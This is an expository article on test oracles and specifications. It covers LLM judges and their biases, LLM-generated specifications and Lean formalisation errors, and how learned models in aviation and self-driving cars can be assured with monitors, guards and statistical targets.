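People had to write all 243 of those driving rules by hand. A language model already has a lot of general knowledge, such as what traffic lights do, and can process requirements written in ordinary prose. Developers use it as the oracle, to judge each output directly, or they use it to turn a description of what a program should do into a formal specification, which another program then uses to check outputs. People can read and correct such a specification before testing starts. Earlier learned oracles, such as SEER in 2022, were smaller neural networks that researchers trained only to act as oracles.

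### What stands behind a verdict

The review *LLM-Based Test Oracles* sorts these oracles by their source of authority, which is what a tester would cite if a verdict were disputed. It distinguishes seven sources and illustrates them with the leap-year function. The last column gives the number of studies, out of 83, that rely mainly on each source.

| Source of authority | What settles whether 1900 is a leap year | Studies |
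|---|---|---|
| A written description of the intended behaviour | The rule about centuries in the documentation | 35 |
| The current code or its tests | Whatever the function returns today | 17 |
| The language model's own knowledge | Whatever the model learned in training | 17 |
| A person | Criteria that somebody supplies for this judgement | 7 |
| A separate implementation | Another program's answer | 5 |
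| An earlier version | The last release's answer | 2 |
| General signs of failure | Nothing, unless the function crashes | 0 |

Only the language model's own knowledge has no counterpart in Barr and colleagues' older classification. The review distinguishes this knowledge from a written description by whether anyone can inspect the standard. The prompt "decide whether this output is correct" does not describe any behaviour, so the standard stays in the model's parameters. The sentence "years divisible by 100 are not leap years unless they are also divisible by 400" is a specification, even if a language model wrote it.

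An oracle that uses written documentation and one that relies on a model's weights may return the same verdict on whether 1900 is a leap year, but they differ in how a wrong verdict can be corrected. If the documentation leaves out the exception for years divisible by 400, the oracle will reject the correct answer for 2000, and somebody can find the omission and fix it. If the standard is in the weights, there is no written rule to correct. The model may give a reason for its verdict, but nothing guarantees that it will apply the same reason to the next one.

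The label "LLM as a judge" describes how an oracle computes its verdict, but not the source that the verdict relies on. Of the 22 studies that use a language model this way, eight rely mainly on a written description and nine on the model's own knowledge. The review ranks sources by how well a tester can defend a verdict based on them. This ranking is conceptual and doesn't measure error rates, so a careless specification can do worse in practice than a well-tested second program. The reviewed studies offer limited evidence on this, because 52 of them compared the oracle with known oracles and only 13 checked whether it caught deliberately planted faults.

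### Computable, repeatable and accurate

A language model produces its answer one token (a word or part of one) at a time. If developers limit the length of the answer and treat anything unreadable as "no verdict", a model used as a judge always halts, so it is a computable oracle like the sorting check.

A language model judge may give different verdicts on the same output, because language models usually choose each token at random from the likely ones. Developers can make a judge more repeatable by always taking the most likely token, or they can store each verdict and reuse it. Neither step makes the verdict right, since even a judge that accepts everything is perfectly repeatable. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study of two small judges whose results were highly repeatable but correlated only weakly with those of a human panel.

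The same paper lists known biases of language-model judges. When a judge compares two answers, their order can affect its choice. Scoring each answer in a separate prompt avoids this. Judges also recognise and favour their own text, which later work linked to how familiar the text is to the model. This bias is harder to remove because it recurs when the test is repeated. According to another study that the paper cites, a panel of small judges from different model families can match human ratings better than one large judge, perhaps because the small judges have different biases.

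### Agreement with experts

Developers usually assess a judge's accuracy by comparing its verdicts with people's. For *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended legal tasks, three legal experts and the language model Qwen3.6-27B marked answers against rubrics, or lists of points to check. The experts marked 50 test cases for about $221 in total. On average, the model and an expert agreed on 79.36% of the rubric items.

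Two markers would agree on some items by luck. Cohen's κ allows for this:

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

*LexRubric* reports an average κ of 0.589, which implies that chance alone would produce agreement on about half the items. Correcting for chance agreement matters most when bad answers are rare. If 10% of answers are bad, a judge that accepts every answer agrees with a perfect marker 90% of the time, but its κ is 0.

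*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports higher agreement (89.3%, κ = 0.76) on 664 rubric items. The human markers were two of the paper's authors, who may have understood the rubrics better than outsiders would. The judge also supplied the reward for training another model, and the 664 items came from ten stages of that training. A single average can't show whether agreement fell as the model learned what the judge accepts.

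Experts may hardly agree with each other when they have no clear standard. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five people judged each of ten pairs of research reports produced by an automated system. GPT-5.5 matched 68% of the individual human choices, while two people who judged the same pair agreed only 58% of the time. The paper suggests that the judge may track the experts' consensus better than a typical expert does, but any judge that sides with the majority gets this result. If four out of five people prefer the first report, a judge that also prefers it agrees with 80% of them, while only six of the ten possible pairs of people, or 60%, agree with each other. The comparison shows that the judge's choices are typical of the group, but the group may be wrong. The 68% figure is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 54% to 80%, because there were only ten pairs of reports.

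In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong and Nutanong, 2026), three trained examiners and 26 language models marked the same 15 answers from the Thai bar examination, using the official grading regulation and a reference answer. On ten of the answers, the written rules covered everything to be scored, and all 29 markers gave similar marks. On the contested answers, one examiner read the rules differently from the other two. Of the language models, 22 scored in or near the range of the two who agreed, and none reproduced the third examiner's reading. Counting markers can't settle which reading is correct. Akarajaradwong and Nutanong warn that choosing a judge for its agreement with a human panel will build in the majority's reading.

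This suggests writing clearer rubrics, and Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested a way to do this automatically. They found the parts of each rubric on which five language-model judges disagreed most, then had another language model rewrite those parts. The judges' consensus increased, though on two of the three data sets the change did not meet the criterion Han and Kim had set in advance. Agreement with expert ratings did not detectably change. Kendall's τ, which measures how closely two rankings match on a scale from −1 to 1, moved by −0.007 (95% interval −0.037 to 0.021). A likely reason is that the procedure uses no expert ratings. Making a vague rule precise means choosing one of its possible meanings, and the editing model had no evidence of which one the experts meant.

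### Judging a program by its outputs

A language model can also judge code against a prose description of the task. Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *Inferring Code Correctness from Specification*, propose a method called TRAILS for cases where no tests or examples exist. It works in four steps:

1. The language model reads the description and lists scenarios that the program should handle, three in the experiments.
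2. The model writes inputs for each scenario, and TRAILS runs the program on them. If an input crashes the program, the model tries to repair the input. TRAILS discards the input if the repairs fail.
3. The model receives the description, one input and the program's output, and answers "correct" or "incorrect". It does not see the code.
4. TRAILS accepts the program if the model approved a large enough share of the outputs, such as 80%.

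Hiding the code from a language model can help it catch a wrong output. In one task, Alice and Bob play a coin game, and Alice should win on one input because she goes first. When the model was given the faulty code, it followed the program's logic and accepted "Bob" as the winner, but it found the mistake when given only the description, the input and the output.

Tambon and Papadakis checked the verdicts against a benchmark's tests in one data set and annotated labels in the other. They scored them with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and about 0 for guessing. On the easier data set, the model Qwen3-Coder scored 0.612 when shown the code and asked directly, and 0.661 with TRAILS. The largest relative gain, 39%, came on the harder set, where the same model's score rose from 0.186 to 0.259, which is still much closer to guessing than to perfection. The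 three models in the study were medium-sized and can run on a single consumer graphics card, so stronger models may do better.

The approval threshold compensates for the judge's false alarms, but it also lets bugs through. TRAILS checks at most nine outputs per program. At an 80% threshold, it accepts a program with eight approvals out of nine (89%), even if the model correctly rejected the ninth output. TRAILS can also miss bugs because it discards inputs that crash the program. One program handled two of its three cases properly but recursed forever in the third, so TRAILS discarded every input for that case and the model approved the rest.

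The study also reran each method three times. When asked directly about the harder set, Qwen3-Coder called 102 programs correct at least once, but only 33 of them were correct and judged so every time. TRAILS did slightly better, with 81 out of 229. These figures combine repeatability and accuracy, because some of the remaining programs received inconsistent verdicts and others were wrongly called correct every time.

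### From a comment in the code to a rule

An ordinary test might require that sum(20, 22) equal 42, which is one line of a point-based specification. An *axiomatic oracle* requires that sum(*a*, *b*) equal *a* + *b* for all inputs. *Tratto* (Molinelli, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2025) generates such rules from Java code and its documentation. It first decides whether a comment implies a rule, then builds the rule one symbol at a time. At each step, a conventional program lists the symbols that would keep the rule valid Java, and a language model fine-tuned for the task chooses one. For example, Tratto derives the rule that an index must be at least 0 from a comment describing the parameter as "the series index (zero based)".

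To decide which rules were right, the researchers extracted 389 reference rules by hand from 15 Java projects, and at least two researchers reviewed each one. They counted incomplete rules as wrong, such as "the result is not null" for a method that returns a positive whole number. Tratto produced 186 right rules and 72 wrong ones, while GPT-4o produced 217 right and 701 wrong. The published recall figures, 52% for Tratto and 89% for GPT-4o, leave out the cases where a tool wrote a wrong rule instead of no rule. Tratto found 48% of all 389 reference rules, and GPT-4o found 56%. A rule counted as right if it matched the researchers' reading of the code and its documentation, which may itself misstate what users need.

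### Building a specification from the top down

Lee and Heo (2026), in *Expecto*, start from a longer description, such as a programming exercise. In one, a grid with *n* rows and *m* columns contains some walls, and a bomb destroys every wall in its row and column. The program must say whether one bomb can destroy all the walls and, if so, where to put it. Expecto proceeds as follows:

1. A language model writes the top-level rule. If the program answers "possible", its position must be inside the grid and a bomb there must destroy every wall. If it answers "impossible", no position inside the grid may do so. The phrases "inside the grid" and "destroys every wall" stay in words for now.
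2. Expecto checks the rule's syntax and tests it on known examples. In one example, the grid is a single cell with a wall, and the right answer is "possible" at row 1, column 1. A constraint solver treats the phrases still in words as unknowns and works out whether any meaning for them would make the rule accept the example.
3. If no meaning would, the language model receives the error and tries again, up to three times.
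4. The language model formalises one of the remaining phrases, perhaps introducing new ones. The cycle repeats until none are left.

Suppose the model defines "inside the grid" by counting rows from 0, so that row *x* must satisfy 0 ≤ *x* < *n*. In the example, *x* and *n* are both 1, so the rule fails however the model later defines "destroys every wall". Expecto can therefore reject the definition before the model writes the rest of the specification. At each step, Expecto also generates three alternative versions and continues with the one that has the fewest phrases still in natural language. The finished specification accepts any bomb position that works, whereas an answer key would typically list only one.

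Lee and Heo used GPT-4.1-mini and judged each finished specification by test cases. The specification had to accept every correct output in the tests. For the exercises, it also had to reject more than half of a set of wrong outputs, which they made by shuffling correct outputs between inputs. For real Java code in the Defects4J collection, it had to reject the result of at least one test that exposes a known bug.

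| Benchmark | Specifications attempted | Met both conditions | Accepted right outputs but too weak | Met both, best version of an earlier tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (basic exercises) | 164 | 103 | 42 | 86 |
| APPS (competition problems) | 127 | 59 | 51 | 24 |
| Defects4J (real Java methods) | 501 | 42 | 401 | 14 |

On the real code, 80% of the specifications accepted all the right outputs but missed the bug. One of the earlier tool's failures on the exercises was an extremely weak specification for checking whether two squares intersect, which required only that the answer be "YES" or "NO".

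The specifications also depend partly on correct outputs that somebody supplied. Expecto was given three for each exercise. Without them, the number of specifications that met both conditions fell from 103 to 93 on HumanEval+ and from 59 to 40 on APPS.

Passing the tests doesn't establish that a specification is right for other inputs, as Lee and Heo acknowledge. In one of their own examples, a Java method computes how many ways there are to choose *k* items from *n*, and should report an error if the result is too large for its number format. According to the documentation, 66 is the largest *n* for which *every* such result fits. Expecto's specification treats any *n* above 66 as invalid and requires the method to return no result. But there are only 4,950 ways to choose 2 items from 100, and that number fits easily, so the specification rejects a correct answer. Lee and Heo present the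 specification as an accurate account of the method's precondition, and it does expose the bug they were looking for.

### What a proof checker leaves open

In mathematics, writing a specification is unusually easy to separate from checking a proof against it. Lean is a language for stating theorems and writing proofs, and its kernel is a small proof checker of the kind that Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod describe. The formal statement of the theorem acts as the specification. A language model can write both the statement and the proof, but the kernel checks only the proof.

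The kernel can't detect a mistranslated claim. One example is the claim that *n*² − 10*n* is never negative when *n* is a natural number. It is false, since *n* = 5 gives 25 − 50 = −25. In Lean, however, subtraction on natural numbers stops at 0, so 25 − 50 is 0. If the translator declares everything to be a natural number, the formal version is true and easy to prove, and the kernel will accept the proof.

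Some mistranslations are easier to notice than others. If the formal statement is false, every attempt to prove it fails, and the failures may prompt someone to recheck it. If its assumptions contradict each other, anyone can prove it, just as contradictory domain assumptions make any specification seem adequate. If the statement is true but differs from the intended one, someone may prove it without suspecting an error.

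In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on five collections of Lean problems used to test AI provers. Counting different editions of the same collection separately, they found 398 defects that a computer could confirm, such as false statements and contradictory assumptions. Of these, 208 were in ProverBench, mainly because it declared problems as axioms. Lean accepts an axiom without proof, so a prover could "solve" such a problem by citing the axiom. Finding other faults required a human reader. For example, one translation of a textbook exercise omitted the condition that a vector space has finite dimension, so the formal theorem is more general than the one in the book.

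These defects can raise or lower scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 problems with confirmed faults that neither of two AI provers could solve. After corrections, one prover solved three and the other two. In another collection, the faulty statements were weaker than the originals, and correcting them lowered the provers' scores.

Even carefully reviewed collections contain such errors. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a library of 7,559 Lean statements, many of them unsolved research problems. People with expertise in Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution. Contributors have so far corrected 291 statements that did not match the intended meaning. In a later audit of a fixed set of 100 statements, 14 were unfaithful. Seven were slightly different problems of at least equal difficulty, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended. The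 paper treats 14% as a lower bound. Some errors begin in the English text, which may omit a condition that mathematicians take for granted.

Language models can help to find these faults, but there is again no formal oracle for judging whether an English sentence and a formal one match. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 pairs of English and Lean statements and asked whether they contained particular types of error. It found 91% of the known errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. It did worst on errors in the English problem itself, and next worst on mistakes in translating a problem's assumptions or goal.

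Asking a model to check its own translation may be less reliable still. *AIProver* (2026) prompts the model to match each clause of the English theorem to part of its Lean statement, then look for anything extra in the Lean. But *AI4SLT* (2026), which describes a Lean library for the theory of machine learning, reports three false statements that survived several rounds of self-checking by an AI agent. The agent kept failing to prove them and proposed increasingly drastic changes to the proofs. A person found the errors by constructing counterexamples.

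*Formal Conjectures* also checks its statements indirectly. More than a third of them are simple facts that should follow if the definitions are right, and AI provers regularly try to prove or disprove the rest. A surprisingly easy proof often reveals a faulty statement. Writing the statement before the proof also helps. When OpenAI announced a result about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, its Lean proof used a statement already in the library, with only technical adjustments, so its system could not have made the problem easier by choosing its own wording. People still have to judge whether the library's wording states the problem correctly.

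People don't always agree on whether a formal statement matches the intended problem. In 2025 an AI system called Aristotle proved a formal version of Erdős Problem 124, a question in number theory. *Formal Conjectures* reports that the statement contained an unintended extra assumption but that the proof didn't rely on it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that the system exploited a weaker version of the problem than Erdős had intended. An unused assumption is harmless because the proof still works without it. But if the formal problem was easier than the one Erdős meant, part of his question may still be open, even though the kernel accepted the proof.

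## Should safety-critical systems use learned models that lack an actionable specification?

A mathematician who finds a faulty statement in a Lean library can correct it before it does much harm, but a fault in the specification of an aircraft or a medical device may be discovered only when somebody is hurt. Engineers therefore have to decide in advance whether to use a learned model in such a system when nobody can specify the model's correct outputs.

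### Building only what engineers can specify

Goodloe thinks engineers should build the systems for which they have actionable specifications and leave the others to basic research. He credits the safety of air transport to the practice of tracing software back to requirements and testing it against them, and he warns against giving this up "for the sake of expediency". But he allows that if nobody can specify the learned component, a specification that relies on other components may still be enough to keep the system safe.

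Goodloe also considers a proposal to license learned models, much as states license pilots. A model that replaces a human operator could take the same examination. But licensing often also requires a minimum age and an apprenticeship, which can last years and weeds out people who can't cope when a situation becomes chaotic. He objects that nobody understands what maturity and mentoring contribute well enough to build an equivalent for a model.

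He says the most compelling uses of machine learning in autonomous systems are tasks such as perception, which have no effective conventional solution. But his rule excludes most of these tasks and permits learned models mainly where engineers could manage without them.

Neogi (2025), in *Developing AI/ML Components (and their Standards) for Civil Aviation*, proposes that aviation start with learned models on the ground, in design, analysis and maintenance, for example to search databases of safety reports. In flight, it should begin with functions that have clearly defined requirements, outputs that can be checked, and a way to intervene when an output is wrong. Standards should first cover functions that have actionable specifications and that engineers already know how to build and assure by traditional means. One advantage is that the conventional program can serve as a pseudo-oracle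 for the learned one. Neogi gave the same advice at a meeting with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 2024, warning that premature standards or deployment could set back the entire industry.

Being able to check an output and being able to correct it are separate conditions. A monitor that detects a bad steering command half a second before a crash leaves too little time to correct it. Neogi lists the lack of a safe default state and a pilot's inability to intervene among the considerations that may dominate the safety of a learned component. Perception outputs are hard to both check and correct, so perception would come late in her order.

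### Statistical guarantees in place of proof

Bensalem and colleagues would allow learned perception but ask for a weaker guarantee. Since they don't expect any learned model to be free of failures, they aim for a statement of the form

*P*(error ≤ ε) > 1 − δ,

which limits the error rate to ε with confidence 1 − δ. They don't expect a model to achieve this alone either, so they run a monitor beside it. The monitor sorts past inputs into groups with similar features and draws a box around each group in the space of those features. A box is positive if it represents good decisions by the model and negative if it represents bad ones. When a new input arrives, the monitor accepts the model's decision if the input falls in a positive box and rejects it if the input falls in a negative one.

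The guarantee has two parts: how often a box's verdict is wrong for the inputs inside it, and how likely a future input is to fall inside a box for which the monitor can produce a verdict. Bensalem and colleagues leave the mathematics of combining the two to future work.

Suppose such a monitor accepts 90% of a pedestrian detector's outputs, and at most 0.1% of the accepted ones are wrong. Then at most 0.09% of all outputs are wrong and get past the monitor. But if the camera takes ten pictures a second, the monitor also raises an alarm about once a second, and the car has to respond somehow. As Bensalem and colleagues point out, a monitor that rejects every output makes the model safe but useless. The boxes also depend on the labels. If annotators labelled wheelchair users as background, a box full of missed wheelchair users counts as positive.

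Someone also has to choose ε. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives such limits from the safety target for a whole aircraft function. Its example is a function that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. Losing the warning counts as a "minor" failure because the pilots also watch for signs, so the function may fail up to once in 1,000 flight hours. An earlier safety analysis sets the learned component's failure limit at 2 × 10⁻⁴ per flight, after allowing for an average of two signs. The component examines 12 successive images and confirms a sign if it detects one in enough of them.

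Suppose the threshold is six images out of 12 and the model misses the sign in one image out of ten. If the misses were independent, the component would fail to confirm about one sign in 20,000, well within the limit. But at the top taxi speed of 15.4 metres a second, all 12 images have to be taken within 1.2 seconds. The model has to detect the sign from 85 metres, and the aircraft travels about 66 of those metres while the pilot takes three seconds to react and then brakes. Glare that hides the sign in the first image will probably hide it in the last. If the model always missed either all 12 or none, the component would miss one sign in ten, hundreds of times the limit.

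Pai explains that aviation currently sets failure probability targets only for hardware. For software, regulators ask for a rigorous development process, which becomes stricter as the consequences of failure worsen. He expects them to require both a probability target and a rigorous process for learned components, and says that the available guidance doesn't explain how to derive a model's performance requirements from a safety target.

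The approach suits minor failures better than catastrophic ones. The limit for catastrophic failures is about 10⁻⁹ per hour, a million times stricter than for minor ones, and testing can't establish a rate that low. Bensalem and colleagues accept that their guarantee is weaker than a proof that failures never happen, but they think no such proof is feasible in an uncertain environment.

### Simpler components around the model

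*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a third approach, which is to trust the learned model as little as possible. This approach starts from the premise that engineers need near-complete understanding of any critical component and can't have it for a learned one.

Such understanding makes testing more informative. If a system has run for *n* hours without failing and testers know nothing else about it, Bloomfield and Rushby put the chance that it will run for another *n* hours without failing at about 50–50. But if conventional assurance, which includes checking the software against its specification, has already made engineers 95% confident that it contains no critical faults, a method called conservative Bayesian inference supports a forecast of about 10*n* failure-free hours. Ten thousand hours of testing can then justify a first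 year in which a small fleet flies 100,000 hours, and that year's experience helps to justify the next. Engineers can therefore justify more confidence in conventional software than Butler and Finelli found testing alone could support. The same argument may not work for learned models, because nobody has grounds for the initial 95% confidence.

Engineers can instead place a *guard* around the model, a conventional component that checks the model's behaviour during operation and overrides it when necessary. For example, a geofence monitor becomes a guard if it can also turn the aircraft back, regardless of what the learned controller commands. The guard has an actionable specification even though the controller has none. Goodloe's allowance covers this case, so his position and the dependability view agree on such systems.

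Designers can sometimes change the task to make a guard possible. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that an automated shuttle bus could run on its own track instead of sharing the road, so it would not need a sophisticated perception system.

### When the guard also has to see

A self-driving car on a public road is harder to safeguard. Conventional software can check each planned movement against the car's record of nearby objects, but a learned model produces that record, so the software can't account for objects the model fails to detect.

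One remedy is a guard with its own, simpler sensing, such as radar that triggers emergency braking when something is ahead. Engineers can assure such a device by conventional means, but it handles only some hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a US study that sorted 5.9 million accidents involving human drivers into 37 categories. They also report American Automobile Association tests in which existing emergency braking systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but not at all effective against sideways collisions at junctions. A crude guard also raises false alarms, because it can't distinguish a cardboard box from a solid obstacle and may brake hard for either.

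The other remedy is a second learned perception system, built differently from the first. As with programs written by separate teams, nobody can feasibly show that the two fail independently. Bloomfield and Rushby add that some scenes are hard for any system to interpret. They doubt that any training set would have included an event like one in San Francisco, where a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her under a self-driving car.

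Combining several sources can also introduce new faults. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona struck and killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, then classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unidentified object and a bicycle, and with each change it lost its estimate of where she was heading. Bloomfield and Rushby say better methods of combining sensors are now in use, but nobody knows how to assure them.

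Their preferred design has layers, like the protection of a nuclear power station, where an ordinary control system runs the plant, a second system steps in if the plant leaves a safe range, and a third shuts it down. In a car, the first two layers could both use learned perception, with conventional emergency braking as the third. The learned layers then only need to be shown to keep emergency stops rare enough for people to tolerate. Engineers could also fit several backup guards, such as one for slow traffic and another for motorways, and use an assured detector to switch between them.

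This design reduces how much safety depends on perception but doesn't remove the dependence. If the backup can't recognise a hazard, such as a car approaching from the side, safety still depends on the learned layers. The argument for the design is only as strong as the evidence that the backup covers the hazards that matter, and Bloomfield and Rushby say this coverage needs careful justification for a self-driving car.

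### Intent, correctness and innocuity

A guard that follows its specification can still be a guard against the wrong thing. The FAA and NASA are considering a framework that treats this as a separate question, according to Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*. It could give software that doesn't fit existing standards, such as learned models, another route to approval. Under this framework a product is safe if it has the three properties listed in Lehman's slides, known as the *Overarching Properties*:

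- *Intent*: the specification is correct and complete with respect to what people want.
- *Correctness*: the implementation does what the specification demands, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- *Innocuity*: nothing else in the implementation has an unacceptable impact.

A computable oracle derived from the specification can help check whether a system meets that specification, but not whether the specification captures what the customer needs. Suppose the pedestrian detector with the three faulty label rules has two customers. One runs a closed test track where only adults walk and nothing reflects them, and the other sells cars for city streets. The rules may suit the test track, but they are dangerous in the city. An oracle built from the rules gives the same verdicts for both customers, because it uses only the rules, the picture and the detector's output. However many verdicts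 it gives, they can't show whether the rules meet a customer's needs. That evidence must come from other sources, such as accident records, tests of the whole car, or advice from somebody who uses a wheelchair.

Bloomfield and Rushby define intent differently, as a comparison of the specification with written requirements. A separate, earlier step establishes that those requirements make the system safe in its environment. Engineers can then treat intent as verification, but they still have to compare the requirements with the need in the earlier step.

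### A runway system on paper

Paul and colleagues, most of them at GE Aerospace, applied the three properties to a hypothetical system in a study for the FAA, published in July 2026. The system would keep an aircraft on the runway's centre line after touchdown, for instance if the pilots had lost consciousness. They assumed the strictest level of development rigour, DAL A, because a failure could be catastrophic.

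Cameras on the nose and both wings each feed a separate unit. In each unit, a filter rejects pictures unlike those in the training data, and a neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to the runway. A flight management system combines the three pairs of estimates and steers through the autopilot. The study uses a network that other researchers had trained on 179,327 pictures of one simulated runway, all taken from the right wing of one simulated aircraft. The network's squared error on test pictures was four to six times as large at night as in other conditions.

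The main correctness requirement on the network is that it "shall compute the angle" between the aircraft and the runway. This isn't actionable, because it doesn't specify how accurate the estimate has to be. If the true angle is 2 degrees, an oracle has no basis for accepting or rejecting an estimate of 2.3. Adding a tolerance would solve the problem during testing, since the simulator provides the true angle, but most perception tasks have no such convenient source of true values. None of the listed requirements covers the distance from the centre line, which the network also estimates and the flight management system uses. Paul and colleagues present the requirements as examples, and leave the quality of at least one of them outside the scope of the study.

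Innocuity is harder to adapt. In ordinary software, engineers can look for code that no requirement calls for, such as unused library functions, but they can't sort a network's parameters this way. Paul and colleagues instead ask engineers to list every way the component could contribute to a hazard, including an ordinary mistake on an unfamiliar picture, and to mitigate each either in the component or downstream. They argue that no part of the network can then have an unacceptable impact. That follows only if the list is complete, which they acknowledge is hard to prove.

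The three cameras are one such mitigation, because a single unit cannot detect its own wrong answer. The flight management system must announce a failure when all three units disagree for ten consecutive cycles. This rule doesn't apply if two units give the same wrong angle, and networks trained on similar pictures may well make the same mistakes. An announcement also achieves little unless something else can take over. In one of the study's two scenarios, there is no human to take over, and the aircraft is already moving along the runway.

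Intent depends largely on people, and Paul and colleagues expect customers, engineers, regulators and others to specify, audit and agree on the operating conditions. The requirements must be correct, complete and verifiable, and the training data must suit the operating conditions and contain no wrong samples. The study sets out what engineers would have to show under each property but doesn't supply the evidence, and it doesn't represent FAA policy. Its open questions include how to define an unusual picture for the filter, how to assign a failure probability to a learned model, and how to test whether a data set is representative.

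### What regulators and the National Academies ask for

Aviation regulators have so far published more about the process than about what a learned model must output. Citing the FAA's 2024 roadmap, Paul and colleagues write that what a model learns from its training data serves as low-level requirements, that a model's requirements are difficult to trace to higher-level ones, and that the policy is to use existing standards where they fit. Citing the 2023 roadmap of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), they add that a detailed account of the operating conditions is needed to write requirements for the training and test data and to set error tolerances. When Pai wrote in 2025, the industry's own guidelines were still in preparation.

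Requirements on data are attractive because a computer can check some of them, for example by counting how many pictures show rain. But a model can be wrong about rainy pictures even if the data contains the required number. Such requirements may also depend on what the people who write them think of. The study's requirement is that training data exercise all "known" variations, other than deliberate attacks, that can affect the output, so a data set with no wheelchair users complies if nobody thought of them.

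The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) takes a similar approach in more detail. It treats the data as a learned component's specification, which it says will always be incomplete. Engineers would divide the operating conditions into scenarios, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing, and set a target accuracy for each, with stricter targets where mistakes do more harm. If children had their own scenario, a model could not make up for errors about them with good results on everyone else. The National Academies also recommend that several teams write the requirements independently, and regard close agreement as an important sign that the requirements are valid. Such agreement is evidence about intent from outside the specification, though the teams could all overlook the same thing.

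To handle inputs that no scenario anticipates, the National Academies want each learned component to have a novelty detector, which raises an alarm when an input is too unfamiliar to process reliably. The system could then act cautiously, for example by slowing down until the camera has a better view. But novelty detectors are usually learned too, and they are hard to test. If engineers can collect pictures of a new kind of vehicle, they will normally train the model on them, so the vehicle is no longer new. A novelty detector's measured error rate is therefore meaningful only if the novelties engineers already know about resemble those still to come, which nobody can check before the system is in use.

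The National Academies find that today's learned components don't yet meet the standards for safety-critical use. The statistical assumptions behind them give too little weight to rare events, and nobody can guarantee that they perform equally well in all operating conditions. The National Academies say that engineers must redesign these components to keep a verified level of accuracy throughout the conditions in which they operate, but don't conclude that engineers should avoid them. Verifying that accuracy for pedestrians would still require somebody to decide which outputs are right in each scenario.
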